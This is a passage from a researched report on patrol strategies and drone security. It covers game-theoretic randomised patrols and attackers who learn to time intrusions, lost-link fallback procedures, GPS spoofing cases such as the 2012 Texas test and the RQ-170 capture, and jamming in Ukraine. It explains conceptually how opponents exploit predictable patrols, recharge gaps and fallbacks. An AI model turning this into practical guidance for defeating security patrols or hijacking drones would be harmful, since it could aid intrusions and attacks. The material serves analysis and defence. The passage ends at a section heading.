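Watching helps an attacker more when one patroller has to travel between sites. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) models a patroller who works from a base one period away from every site and must pass through it between visits. An attack takes two periods, and the attacker can see only the site he has chosen. With ten sites, the patroller would intercept 10% of attackers who couldn't see her. An attacker who can see her should begin in the second period after she leaves his site. In the first period she is at the base and could come back, but by the second she may be at another site and unable to return in time. Her best response is to stay at the base about half the time, so that the attacker can't be sure she has gone to another site. She still intercepts only 2.6% of attackers. As the number of sites grows, the reduction in her interception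 rate approaches a factor of four.

An attacker in this model doesn't need to learn how often the patroller leaves the base, because waiting for the second period is best however often that is. In general, how long an intruder must watch depends on what the intruder has to learn. An intruder can notice a fixed rotation in two rounds. To estimate a site's 10% chance of a visit to within five percentage points, an intruder would have to watch the random patrol for about 140 periods, and would still not know when the next visit was coming.

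### Travel limits and the defender who commits first

The vehicle in the ten-site example could reach any site in one period. If the sites lie along a road, one period apart, it needs nine periods to travel from one end to the other. An intruder whose attack takes four periods can wait until the vehicle is at one end, attack the other and succeed every time. As Duan and colleagues explain, no choice of probabilities can help when an attack takes less time than the journey between the two sites farthest apart. The commander would need more vehicles, a shorter stretch of road or a barrier that slows the intruder.

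Designers usually describe a random patrol as a Markov chain on a graph. The graph shows the sites and the routes between them, and the chain gives the probability of each next move from the current site. At a crossroads, for example, the vehicle might go north 50% of the time, east 30% and back the way it came 20%. The vehicle needs only a short table of these probabilities and a source of random numbers, so it can keep patrolling when its link is down.

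To choose the probabilities, researchers use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other learns it before responding. This suits patrols because a vehicle may cover the same ground for weeks while an intruder watches. For a patrol P, the intruder looks for the vehicle position i and the target j that give the lowest chance of a visit within the attack time τ. The defender chooses P to make that lowest chance as high as possible:

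max over P of [ min over i and j of Pr(T_ij ≤ τ) ]

Here T_ij is the time the vehicle takes to first reach j after leaving i. The answer is a guarantee because an intruder who knows less can't do better than this one. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) keeps the same order of moves but minimises the expected time until the patroller discovers the attacker, which suits attacks that do more harm the longer they last.

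*On-the-fly Adaptation of Patrolling Strategies in Changing Environments* (Brázdil, Klaška and colleagues, 2022) lists practical uses of Stackelberg models: police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, air marshals on American flights, US Coast Guard patrols and wildlife protection in Uganda. Organisations used the models mainly to schedule people in these cases, which suggest that the method is practical but don't show how well an unmanned patrol would perform.

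The calculation is difficult on a general map. Even the question of whether some patrol would catch every intruder belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method, so researchers either accept approximate answers or study simpler maps.

### Protecting the weakest point of a fence

*Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) uses a simpler map, a closed loop. In its opening example, four robots patrol a 100-metre fence at one metre per second. If they are evenly spaced and all move the same way, they visit each point every 25 seconds. An intruder needs 20 seconds to get through. The robots would catch 80% of intruders who arrived at random, but none who entered just behind a robot. An intruder with full knowledge can always get through this way when the patrol is deterministic and an attack takes less time than the gap between visits.

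Agmon and colleagues let the robots turn around at random. At each step, all of them go straight with probability p or turn around with probability 1 − p, and turning takes one step. They have to stay evenly spaced and turn together, because if two neighbours moved apart, the gap between them would grow and an intruder in the middle would be harder to catch.

Suppose neighbouring robots on a smaller loop are five segments apart, both facing right, and an intruder needs three steps. The four empty segments between the robots are numbered 1 to 4 from the left. If the robots always go straight, the one on the left reaches segments 1, 2 and 3 in time, but no robot reaches segment 4, directly behind the robot on the right. If each robot instead goes straight with probability p at each step and otherwise turns around, the one on the right can reach segment 4 by turning at once and then going straight,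 which has probability p(1 − p). Segments 2 and 3 are each visited with probability p², and segment 1 is more likely to be visited than the others. The lowest chance of a visit to any segment is greatest when p is one half, where segments 2, 3 and 4 each have a 25% chance.

If an intruder picks one of the four empty segments at random, protecting the weakest point this way reduces the chance of detection from 75% to 34%. A commander who expects intruders to choose this way would do better to keep the robots going straight.

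The algorithm of Agmon and colleagues does the same calculation for longer gaps. It first calculates the chance of detection in each segment as a function of p, using a Markov chain that records the robot's position and direction and stops at the first visit. It then finds the value of p at which the lowest of these curves is highest. This value lies either where two curves cross or at the peak of one curve, so the algorithm checks only a limited number of points. Its running time grows with roughly the fourth power of the distance between robots, which remains manageable for long fences, whereas exact methods for general maps can take exponentially longer as the map grows.

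Turning can't help if the intruder needs less than about half the time between robots, because some point is always out of reach. It isn't needed if the intruder needs at least the full time, because the robots can catch every intruder by circling.

### Patrols that remember where they have been

The robots on the fence keep track of which way they are facing, but many Markov-chain patrols choose the next site using only the present one. In a corridor, a vehicle on such a patrol keeps reversing and takes a long time to reach the far end. *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2026) gave the vehicle extra internal states so that its next move could also depend on how it reached its present site.

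They tested this on a map of 18 indoor patrol locations at the University of Coimbra in Portugal. For an intruder who needs 159 seconds, memory raised the lowest chance of capture from 6% to 26%. On a map of 12 police patrol locations in San Francisco, where direct routes join all the sites, it raised the chance only from 17.3% to 18.1%. Removing the San Francisco routes longer than four minutes made capture less likely with or without memory, but memory then made a larger difference, raising the chance from 7.3% to 9.4%. Memory seems most useful in places with few routes, such as buildings.

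The extra states can also mislead an observer who counts how often the vehicle goes from each site to each other site and assumes that the vehicle has no memory. That observer will reconstruct the simpler patrol. In Coimbra, they would expect a 6% chance of capture, but the actual chance would be 26%.

The 26% guarantee is weaker than it looks because it assumes the intruder knows the vehicle's present site but not its internal state. In a corridor, anyone who has seen the vehicle's last two stops knows which way it is heading. An intruder who used this could probably find a safer moment to attack. The fastest way to cover a corridor is also entirely predictable, because the vehicle simply sweeps back and forth. *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (Duan and Bullo, 2020) therefore treats speed and unpredictability as separate criteria.

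### An attacker that learns by watching

In the models described so far, the intruder either has complete knowledge or follows a simple rule. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated attacker that starts with no knowledge of the patrol method and has limited time to watch, choose a moment and complete one attack.

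The attacker is a small neural network. At every moment, it is told how far the robots are from each site, how fast they are approaching it and how long ago they last visited it. It can learn by watching. If an attack takes 90 seconds, the attacker can wait 90 seconds after any moment, check whether a robot visited each site in that time, and label an attack started there at that moment a success or a failure. It watches for at least half the available time, and continues for as long as it estimates that another opening is almost certain before time runs out. After that, it attacks as soon as it predicts success.

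Ward and colleagues recorded simulated patrols on three maps, with teams of one to twelve robots, and replayed the recordings to five kinds of attacker. Three of the four patrol methods are designed to keep the gaps between visits short. DTAP shares out sites by auction, ER estimates how long each site has gone without a visit, and CBLS adapts through Bayesian learning. In the fourth, RAND, each robot goes to a random neighbouring site but avoids sites that another robot has signalled it is heading for.

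The table shows the success rates of four of the attackers, averaged over the maps, team sizes, watching times and attack durations.

| Patrol method | Attacks at random | Attacks just after a visit | Learns by watching | Knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP | 42% | 57% | 64% | 86% |
| ER | 52% | 42% | 66% | 99% |
| CBLS | 57% | 25% | 71% | 99% |
| RAND | 60% | 25% | 74% | 100% |

The all-knowing attacker is a theoretical limit, since it can predict even the robots' random choices. The fifth attacker, an earlier learning model, did about as well as attacking at random.

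RAND was the worst method against the new attacker, although nobody can predict its individual choices. Its robots sometimes leave large areas empty for a long time, and an attacker can see that no robot is near. DTAP was in one sense the easiest to time, because learning raised the attacker's success by 22 percentage points over attacking at random, compared with 14 for each of the other methods. It was still the safest because it left fewer openings. These results are evidence against RAND's kind of randomness, but Ward and colleagues did not test patrols like those of Agmon and colleagues, which use probabilities chosen to protect the weakest point.

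The number of robots and the length of an attack mattered more than the patrol method. The learning attacker succeeded 91% of the time against one robot and 44% of the time against twelve. Its success rate fell from 88% to 49% when an attack took three minutes instead of 30 seconds. A commander might therefore gain more from another vehicle or a stronger fence than from a better patrol algorithm.

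The attacker learned quickly, succeeding in 60% of trials with five minutes in total, 71% with twenty minutes and 76% with an hour. Early tests showed little improvement beyond that. These robots made many visits in an hour, so an opponent would probably need many days to see as much of a drone that passed each site only twice a day.

Ward and colleagues also recorded three real wheeled robots patrolling an office using RAND. With twenty minutes available and an attack that took 90 seconds, the learning attacker succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 72% for attacking at random. There were only 25 recordings, so the difference is three successes. The attacks were simulated, and the attacker could see every robot all the time and enter anywhere without detection. A real intruder would have to hide while watching and would usually see only part of the patrol. But the simulated attacker could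 not jam radios, damage robots or spend weeks planning, so the test may understate some threats and overstate others.

### Recharge windows

Even a drone that chooses its route at random has to land to recharge or change its battery. If it flies for 40 minutes and then recharges for 20, an intruder who needs 15 minutes can wait until it lands.

In August 2026, researchers modelled this as a game between an attacker and a battery-limited drone that guards a group of valuable targets. The attacker can't see the battery's charge but can watch the drone's path and infer when it will have to leave. In the model, the drone's ability to protect the targets depended mainly on its energy budget. It could provide no security until the budget reached a certain threshold, after which security rose with the budget, to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 when energy was plentiful.

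They also tried to find good strategies for both sides by having two learning programs play against each other. Neither of the two training methods reached a stable result. Each improved for a while and then got worse, and the share of attacks that the drone stopped fell from about 25% to about 9%. The researchers therefore could not establish whether a clever attacker would concentrate on the recharge window, or whether a drone could learn to disguise when it was about to leave. The window is an obvious weakness, but they did not measure how much an attacker would gain from it.

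The owners could have the drone return at a random time between 20 and 40 minutes after takeoff, so that an intruder could no longer plan for a particular minute. The drone would then spend 60% of its time in the air on average, instead of 67%. An intruder already waiting nearby could still attack as soon as it landed, so the variation helps mainly against intruders who need time to get into position. A second drone that took over before the first one left would remove the gap in coverage, but the owners would need another aircraft.

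### Patrolling without communication

Jamming makes it harder for several vehicles to coordinate. In Agmon and colleagues' fence patrol, all the robots have to turn at the same moment. They could do this without radio if they shared a secret key, as in Cox's patent, but they wouldn't know if one robot had broken down or fallen behind. Agmon and colleagues left the problem of teams without reliable communication to future work. In *On Coordination in Practical Multi-Robot Patrol*, Agmon, Fok and colleagues (2012) noted that researchers had produced much theory about coordinated patrols but had rarely built and evaluated them.

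Teams that coordinate more loosely can tolerate some lost messages. *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling* (2024) reports how three patrol methods performed on four maps as communication failed. With four robots, the average time since a site's last visit rose by 13–14% when half the messages failed and by 68–71% when all of them did. With two robots, losing all messages raised it by only 25–29%, probably because two robots have fewer chances to duplicate each other's work.

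In *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026), each simulated robot chooses its next area from its own estimate of where visits are overdue. The robots kept patrolling when bandwidth was limited and when some of them failed. Both sets of tests measured the gaps between visits, but a team can keep its average gap short and still leave openings that a watchful intruder could use.

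The simplest arrangement is to give each vehicle its own sites in advance. In the ten-site example, two vehicles that each choose at random among all the sites catch 57% of intruders who need four periods. If each vehicle has five sites to itself, they catch 59%, because they can't visit the same site at once, and they never need to communicate. But if an opponent destroys one vehicle, its five sites are unprotected and the other vehicle may not know. With shared sites, the survivor would still catch 34% of intruders at any of the ten.

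Switching from one patrol plan to another can itself create an opening, which Brázdil and colleagues call a security hole. It occurs when the old plan would have visited a site shortly after the switch, but the new plan, which takes no account of the old one, leaves that site until later. Suppose a vehicle inspects sites 1 to 10 in order. It loses its link just after inspecting site 8, and its fallback plan starts again from site 1. Site 10 then goes 18 periods between visits instead of 10. An intruder who needs 12 periods could never succeed against either plan alone, but could get through during the switch.

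Brázdil and colleagues reduce such holes by designing the new plan around what the old one has left undone and, in some cases, by randomising the switch. Their method assumes that the defender notices the change and has the computing power to respond, which a vehicle cut off from its control station may lack. Their analysis also assumes that the change comes at the worst moment for the defender. An opponent with a jammer could choose that moment. If every loss of the link sent the vehicle back to site 1, repeated jamming could keep it from reaching site 10.

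## What a vehicle does when it loses its link or its position

A patrol vehicle that returns to site 1 whenever it loses its radio link is following a lost-link procedure. Designers keep these procedures simple so that other people can plan around them, but that simplicity also makes them easy for an opponent to learn and trigger.

### From silence to fallback

In a lost-link procedure, the vehicle starts a timer when it detects that the link has gone silent. If the timer runs out, the vehicle begins a fallback, which continues until the link returns or the fallback ends, possibly in a landing or a crash.

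An advisory committee to the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, reproduced working definitions of these stages from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. An "interruption" is a period when the link is missing, patchy, too slow or unreliable, but the timer has not run out. The "decision time" is the longest wait that the operator has agreed with air traffic control. After that the aircraft enters the lost-link state, defined as one in which it performs "pre-programmed, pre-coordinated and predictable" manoeuvres. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), the link also counts as lost if only one direction fails, so an aircraft that still receives every command may begin its fallback because its status reports no longer get through.

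A longer timer runs out during fewer brief gaps in the link, but it lets the drone fly further with nobody able to stop it. Suppose a drone's link has 40 short gaps in a flight, averaging five seconds each, and the chance that a gap lasts longer than t seconds is exp(−t/5). A ten-second timer would run out in 13.5% of the gaps, or about five times a flight. A 30-second timer would run out in only 0.25%, or about once in ten flights, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 600 metres in that time.

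A longer timer also forces an opponent to keep the link down for longer to trigger the fallback. But if the timer restarts whenever the link comes back, repeated dropouts slightly shorter than the set time leave the operator with little useful control and never trigger the fallback. Designers could instead count the total silence over several minutes, though ordinary bad reception would then trigger the fallback more often.

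The lost-link procedure for the X10, a quadcopter made by the American company Skydio, is typical of small drones (Skydio, 2024). When the link fails, the pilot gets an alert and a timer starts. A drone that was flying an automated task continues it until the timer runs out, while one under manual control stops and hovers. The drone then flies straight to its landing place, at a height and speed that the operator chose before take-off, and lands. The landing place is a home point if the operator set one. If not, it is the last place where the drone tracked a subject, or the take-off point if it tracked nothing. The operator can also set the drone to hover instead of returning.

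Crews of the MQ-9 Reaper prepare an "emergency mission", a route the aircraft should fly by itself if it loses contact. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires this in the planning for every flight, and crews must review it again at each crew handover.

In civil airspace, the FAA's 2016 notice calls for a lost-link route, points to circle, altitudes, communication procedures and places to end the flight if the aircraft cannot be recovered. Controllers must have all this at their desks in its simplest form. An aircraft that loses its link can transmit the code 7400, which appears on controllers' screens. Under the FAA's current *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, the controller then looks up the aircraft's lost-link procedure and arranges for the aircraft to follow it. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller follows the emergency rules. Anyone else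 who receives the code learns that the link has failed, so a military crew has good reason not to transmit it over hostile territory.

### What each fallback protects and exposes

A vehicle that holds position stays where its crew last saw it, which has little downside if the outage is short. A ground vehicle can stop, but a drone that uses satellite navigation to hold its place needs an accurate position fix. An opponent who triggers a hold gets a target that is stationary or circles a known point while its battery runs down.

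A low battery can trigger another fallback. In DroneUp's *Loss of RPIC Control Station Link*, an archived manual for a delivery drone, the response depends on the stage of the flight. A drone that loses contact on its way home continues home, while one that loses contact on its way out holds above the delivery location until its low-battery procedure takes over. An opponent who prolongs the loss of contact could therefore push a vehicle through a series of fallbacks.

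Climbing often restores the link, because hills and buildings no longer block the signal, and it reduces the risk of hitting the ground. The drone needs a working altimeter and clear air above it, but not an accurate position. Climbing also helps an opponent, because it brings a drone that was flying low behind trees or a ridge into view of radar and guns.

Returning to base is meant to save the vehicle, but it relies on an accurate position, enough fuel and a safe route home. An opponent who can trigger a return ends the mission without using a weapon. If the drone flies home in a straight line, its path points to its landing place, and two returns from different places give lines that cross there. Crews can set the home point some distance from themselves, but someone then has to collect the drone.

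A returning drone may regain its link at the edge of the jammed area. If the crew turn it round, it flies back into the jamming, loses the link and starts to return again. A drone with 40 minutes of battery and a ten-minute flight each way has 20 minutes for its task, which four five-minute loops would use up.

If the vehicle continues its mission, the opponent cannot stop the mission by jamming. This suits a survey flight over a fixed area, but it assumes that the plan is still good. Jamming can still prevent the crew from changing the mission or calling the vehicle back, for instance after friendly troops have moved into the area. If the vehicle is armed, the commander must also have decided beforehand whether it may attack without contact.

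Landing at once gets the vehicle out of other aircraft's way, but it is safe only if the ground below is clear and in friendly hands. If the opponent holds the ground, they may capture the vehicle intact, along with its software, recordings and any secret keys aboard.

The last resort is flight termination, the deliberate ending of a flight, usually by bringing the aircraft down where it will do the least harm. The FAA's 2016 notice requires it if nobody can restore the link. The U.S. Air Force's *E/RQ-4 Operations Procedures* (2019), the manual for the high-altitude Global Hawk, has crews select termination and ditching points and sets out who must approve them. Termination protects people on the ground as long as the aircraft can find the chosen point. An opponent can also exploit it to destroy an aircraft by keeping it out of contact long enough.

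### When the fallback does not happen

A lost-link procedure makes a vehicle predictable to its own side only if the vehicle carries it out. On 4 September 2017, a crew in Nevada took over an MQ-1B Predator, an older relative of the Reaper, about 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East. They lost all video and control within a minute of sitting down. The aircraft had been flying normally at 13,000 feet, and it should have begun the emergency mission its pilot had entered.

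Radar operators and the crew of a nearby fighter searched along that route but could not find it with any certainty. The Predator never returned, and its wreckage had not been found when the investigation ended a year later. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributed the loss to a failed link that the crew could not restore, for unknown reasons. The control station's data logs showed no malfunction in the aircraft. Without the wreckage, investigators could not tell whether the emergency mission had failed after starting or had never started.

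Two weeks earlier, another Predator, flying from Incirlik in Turkey, had lost its satellite link and crashed. According to C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017*, the aircraft did not attempt its emergency mission.

The emergency mission can also be out of date. As the aircraft moves, the crew have to change the route's starting point and send the new version over the same link that may be about to fail. A U.S. Department of Defense accident report describes a Reaper's landing crew doing this shortly before they lost the aircraft's signal on final approach and it then crashed. If jamming starts before an update arrives, the aircraft has only the older plan.

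These accidents are too few to show how often fallbacks fail, but they suggest that commanders should keep other aircraft well clear of a drone that has lost its link, even if they know what it ought to do. An opponent who sets an ambush along the expected route also cannot be sure that the drone will follow it.

### Losing the link and the position together

A vehicle that loses only its link still has an accurate position, so it can fly a route home. If it loses only satellite navigation, the operator can compare the video with a map and steer by roads and rivers. When both fail, the vehicle has to carry out its fallback with a missing or false position, and no operator can notice the mistake.

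A missing position is usually less dangerous than a false one, because the software can detect the gap and switch to a fallback that does not need a position. A false position leaves the ordinary return procedure running. Suppose a drone's receiver reports a place 2 km north of where the drone really is. The autopilot flies until the reported position matches home, and the drone is then 2 km south of home. In general:

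true end point = home − (reported position − true position)

The procedure has worked as designed, but on false information. An operator with a working video link would probably see that the landscape was wrong.

Safety calculations can underestimate how often a vehicle will lose its link and satellite navigation together. If each is unavailable 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable at once only 0.25% of the time. If one opponent jams both, the figure can be as high as 5%, which is twenty times higher. The FAA has historically held that safety analyses should not include sophisticated attackers who set out to interfere with satellite navigation, and its advisory committee thought this should continue for civil drones. A military force that buys a civil drone therefore gets a fallback designed without such attackers in mind.

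### The Texas test of 2012

Drone spoofing was largely confined to the laboratory until 19 June 2012, when researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tried it outdoors at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as the university's own unmodified Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about five feet long and representative of those used by police. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* gives its price as $80,000 and explains that the experiment was possible because civil GPS signals are unencrypted and carry no proof of their origin.

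The helicopter hovered automatically about 60 feet above the ground, some 620 metres from the team's transmitter. When the false signals took over its receiver, its reported position began to drift, so the autopilot flew the other way. A safety pilot stood ready to stop it from going out of control. In this test and others at the university, the team achieved what they call short-term control in three dimensions.

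The vertical results were unexpected because the Hornet Mini takes its height from an altimeter and ignores GPS height. But its navigation software still used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate the helicopter's next position, so the altimeter did not protect it. In the last three demonstrations, a false climb in the GPS data drove the real helicopter downwards.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was technically possible. The demonstration was narrow, and steering a drone accurately is much harder than making it crash. Shepard and colleagues explain that whoever takes over the receiver has to do part of the autopilot's job, which requires knowing the drone's true location to within metres at every moment, modelling how the autopilot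 reacts, and estimating where it is steering the drone.

Later accounts have sometimes overstated the result. Hay (2016), in *Determining Electronic and Cyber Attack Risk Level for Unmanned Aircraft*, a student paper from a US Air Force college, says the team made the drone crash by sending it false altitude information. The team's own article describes a forced descent, not a crash, and attributes it to false speed information. Hay also credits later work by Kerns and others (2014) with complete control of a drone. That work proposed a way to steer a drone in motion, but it relied on a simplified model of how drones fly.

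### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011, six months before the Texas test, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that the CIA had been operating. The aircraft looked largely intact. Iran's government said a cyberwarfare unit had taken control of it near Kashmar, about 225 km from the Afghan border, and landed it safely.

An Iranian engineer gave an American newspaper a more detailed account. According to the engineer, Iran first jammed the drone's communication links, so that it switched to an autopilot mode that guided it home by GPS. False GPS signals then led it to land in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. If the account is true, the capture is the clearest known case of an opponent triggering a lost-link procedure and then corrupting the position data that the procedure relied on.

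American officials, by contrast, first said they had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. An unnamed senior official said there was no sign that hostile fire had brought it down, and some officials claimed it had broken into three pieces, which Iran had put back together for display. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, later said the aircraft had a problem and landed where it was not supposed to. President Obama confirmed that the drone was American and asked Iran to return it, but Iran refused.

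Both sides agree that the United States lost control of the aircraft and that Iran ended up with it, but they disagree on why the link failed and how the aircraft came down. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the question, and each had a reason to promote its own version. Iran could present the capture as a technical victory, while the United States would not have wanted to admit that an opponent could steer its drones.

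Shepard and colleagues consider the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. Some engineers have also argued that it steered mainly by inertial navigation, which needs no outside signal. Iran might have got round the encryption by jamming the military signals and faking civil ones, if the drone's software accepted civil signals after losing the military ones. Experts have offered this only as conjecture, since it depends on how the Americans had programmed the aircraft.

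The drone's condition also does not settle whether it was attacked. One American analyst thought that an intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation fault, but a failure in the command system could still explain the loss as well as an attack could. The Texas test made such an attack more plausible in general, but it is not evidence that one happened here. The test used a small helicopter with civil GPS, hovering a few hundred metres away, whereas the Iranians would have had to land a stealthy jet without destroying it.

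An opponent with missiles that can reach a large drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper has little need to deceive its navigation, because shooting it down is simpler. White, a journalist who covers the American military, reported in August 2026 that roughly 40 MQ-9s had crashed since the United States increased hostilities with Iran in 2025. Most had been shot down over Iran or Africa. The count doesn't show whether jamming had already cut off any of the crews from their aircraft.

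### Navigating without trusted satellites

Authenticated signals are the most direct defence against spoofing. The satellite adds a digital signature to its broadcast, and the receiver rejects signals without a valid one. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues described proposals for civil GPS that were years from use, had no funding and would have left five minutes between checks of each signal. Europe's Galileo satellites have since begun to sign their civil navigation messages. An opponent may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, because a signature proves where a message came from but not that it arrived directly. Signatures also do not prevent jamming.

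An inertial navigation system needs no outside signal. It measures the vehicle's acceleration and rotation and works out how far it has moved from its last known position. Small errors build up quickly because the system adds up acceleration to get speed, then speed to get distance. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after time t is roughly ½bt². With b at 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. With an accelerometer ten times as accurate, the error after ten minutes would still be 180 metres.

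With better instruments, a large aircraft can fly much further after losing satellite navigation. The FAA's advisory committee wrote that commercial systems were accurate enough for a flight to continue to a safe landing even if satellite navigation never came back. These instruments are heavier and cost more, which matters little on a Reaper but a lot on a drone that its owners expect to lose.

Visual navigation compares camera images with a stored map, or tracks how the ground shifts from one picture to the next. Skydio's quadcopter can use it to return without GPS. It works poorly in darkness or fog and over water, snow or fields that look alike, and shelling can change the landmarks the map depends on. GPS became the main navigation sensor on drones largely because it is accurate in any weather. Landing by camera is harder still. The committee heard of unmanned aircraft that had made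 more than 100,000 automatic landings without incident, but these relied on commercial GPS signals together with aids such as laser altimeters. It thought matching a runway to a stored image was promising and needed more research.

These methods are most useful when the vehicle compares them. If the satellite receiver reports a sudden jump of 500 metres and the inertial system has measured no movement of that size, one of them is wrong. The designers have to set a limit on how much disagreement to accept. With the cheaper accelerometer in the example above, that limit has to be more than 18 metres after a minute, or the vehicle will keep raising false alarms. A false position that drifts slowly enough from the true one can stay within the limit.

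Extra navigation units of the same kind protect well against a broken unit but less well against a false satellite signal, because if every unit receives the same false signal, they may all give the same wrong position. The Air Force requires all of a Reaper's combined inertial and satellite units to work at take-off, and a pilot may continue after one fails in flight only if at least two others are fully functional.

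A vehicle that detects a false signal still lacks a true one, so it needs a fallback for flying without satellites. An opponent can trigger that fallback too, by sending a false signal crude enough that the vehicle is sure to detect it. Shepard and colleagues still recommended combining detection with such a fallback, because it would make a successful takeover much harder. The opponent could disrupt a mission but would find it difficult to choose where the vehicle went. Drones that receive their orders through a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming of the command link, but they still need a way to determine their position.

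### Predictable to controllers, but not to an opponent

People who manage airspace want every aircraft to behave predictably when its link fails. *System Considerations*, a US Navy training text, gives this predictability as the purpose of automatic recovery. In 2012, George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with MITRE, argued that manufacturers and operators made air traffic controllers' work harder by using different procedures, and that standard procedures would make lost links easier to handle.

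Lost-link standards are developing slowly. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, describes DO-400, an industry standard for civil lost-link procedures that the FAA would have to consider before it could become official guidance. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports in *B.3.1.8 RPASP* a recommendation to postpone ICAO's rules for operating remotely piloted aircraft until November 2030. The United Kingdom has adopted code 7400, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*. Controllers there protect the airspace around the procedure the operator briefed before take-off and treat a drone that strays far from it like any unknown aircraft.

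A fixed fallback is also easy to test. With five stages of flight, engineers have five cases to try if there is one fallback and twenty if there are four, before they consider weather or damage. In any case they leave untested, the vehicle might do something its own side doesn't expect.

Simple lost-link behaviour also helps an opponent. Researchers who asked American air traffic controllers about lost links suggested, for example, that controllers should get the aircraft's route within two minutes and that the aircraft should then fly for at least four minutes without turning. At 100 metres per second, it would fly 24 km in a straight line in that time. This gives controllers time to move other traffic, but over a battlefield it would make the aircraft an easy target for an air-defence crew.

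The conflict is less severe than it first appears, because the fallback can differ between flights as long as controllers know it for each aircraft they are handling. The FAA's 2016 notice allows for procedures that vary with the aircraft and the operation. A military crew could therefore pick one of four holding points at random before each flight and tell only its own side, as with the four corridors home in the earlier example.

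This protection may last only until the first loss of contact. If the fallback stays the same for the rest of the flight, an opponent can jam the link briefly, watch where the drone goes and be ready the next time. The crew could instead prepare a list of holding points, with a separate random draw for each loss of contact. Friendly units with the list would know where the drone will go each time, while the opponent would have only a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

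But everyone would have to count the same number of link losses. With a 30-second timer, the drone might measure a gap of 31 seconds and move to the next entry on the list, while the control station measures 29 and does not. Rounding and safety margins, as in Cox's patent, would make such mismatches rarer but would not rule them out.

A more cautious arrangement varies the fallback only inside a fixed block of airspace. The drone could choose among several heights and holding points there without telling anyone, and all other aircraft would stay out. Engineers would still have to test each option, but a mistake about which one the drone had chosen would not put it in another aircraft's path. The block would have to be much larger than the space around a single holding point, which is a serious drawback where many aircraft share the sky. An opponent would also eventually learn where the block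 was, and could wait near its edge for the drone to arrive or leave.

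## Keeping drones working under jamming: cables, better radios and onboard guidance

In peacetime, losing the link to a drone is an emergency, and flying it home is usually sensible. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, crews expect jamming every day, and an attack drone that flew home whenever it lost its link would seldom complete an attack. Both armies have therefore looked for ways to keep drones useful under jamming.

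### Losses to jamming

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, reports that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

Data that Ukraine's armed forces gave to RUSI, a British defence institute, show a similar decline for GMLRS, a satellite-guided rocket. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, nearly 70% of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023–2024 and often only about 8% in 2025. Jamming was a significant cause, but Russian air defences also got better at shooting rockets down, so the data don't show how much of the decline jamming caused.

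The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, found that the share of Russia's long-range attack drones "lost" to Ukrainian electronic warfare rose to 45% over two months, apparently in late 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. A drone that disappears because of a fault can look the same as one that jamming sent off course, so the figure may include other losses.

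These weapons need an accurate position more than an operator. First-person-view (FPV) drones depend much more on the link, because a pilot wearing goggles steers them into the target using video from their cameras. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the American think tank CSIS in March 2025, puts the success rate of drones under constant manual control at around 10–20% and attributes the low rate to unskilled operators as well as jamming.

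An FPV drone's link is most likely to fail near the target. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how jammers shrank during 2023 from truck-mounted systems to devices weighing 1–30 kg, which small units could keep beside whatever they wanted to protect. The drone also descends as it attacks, so hills and buildings may block its signal just when the pilot has to make the last corrections.

Armies have responded to jamming with better radios, fibre-optic cables and software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. Crews can combine these methods, but each leaves the operator with a different kind of control and the opponent with a different weakness to exploit.

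| | Better radios | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the drone needs a link | Throughout the attack | Throughout the attack, by cable | Until the operator has marked a target |
| Range | As far as the signal or its relays reach | The length of the cable | The range of the link, plus the last stretch |
| Main added cost | New radios as jammers improve, and relay aircraft | A spool of cable for every flight | A small computer for every drone |
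| What the operator keeps | Full control while the signal lasts | Full control until the cable breaks | The choice of target |
| New regularity | Radio signals and relay positions | A trail of cable, and routes that avoid obstacles | The same reaction to the same picture |

### Radios that are harder to jam

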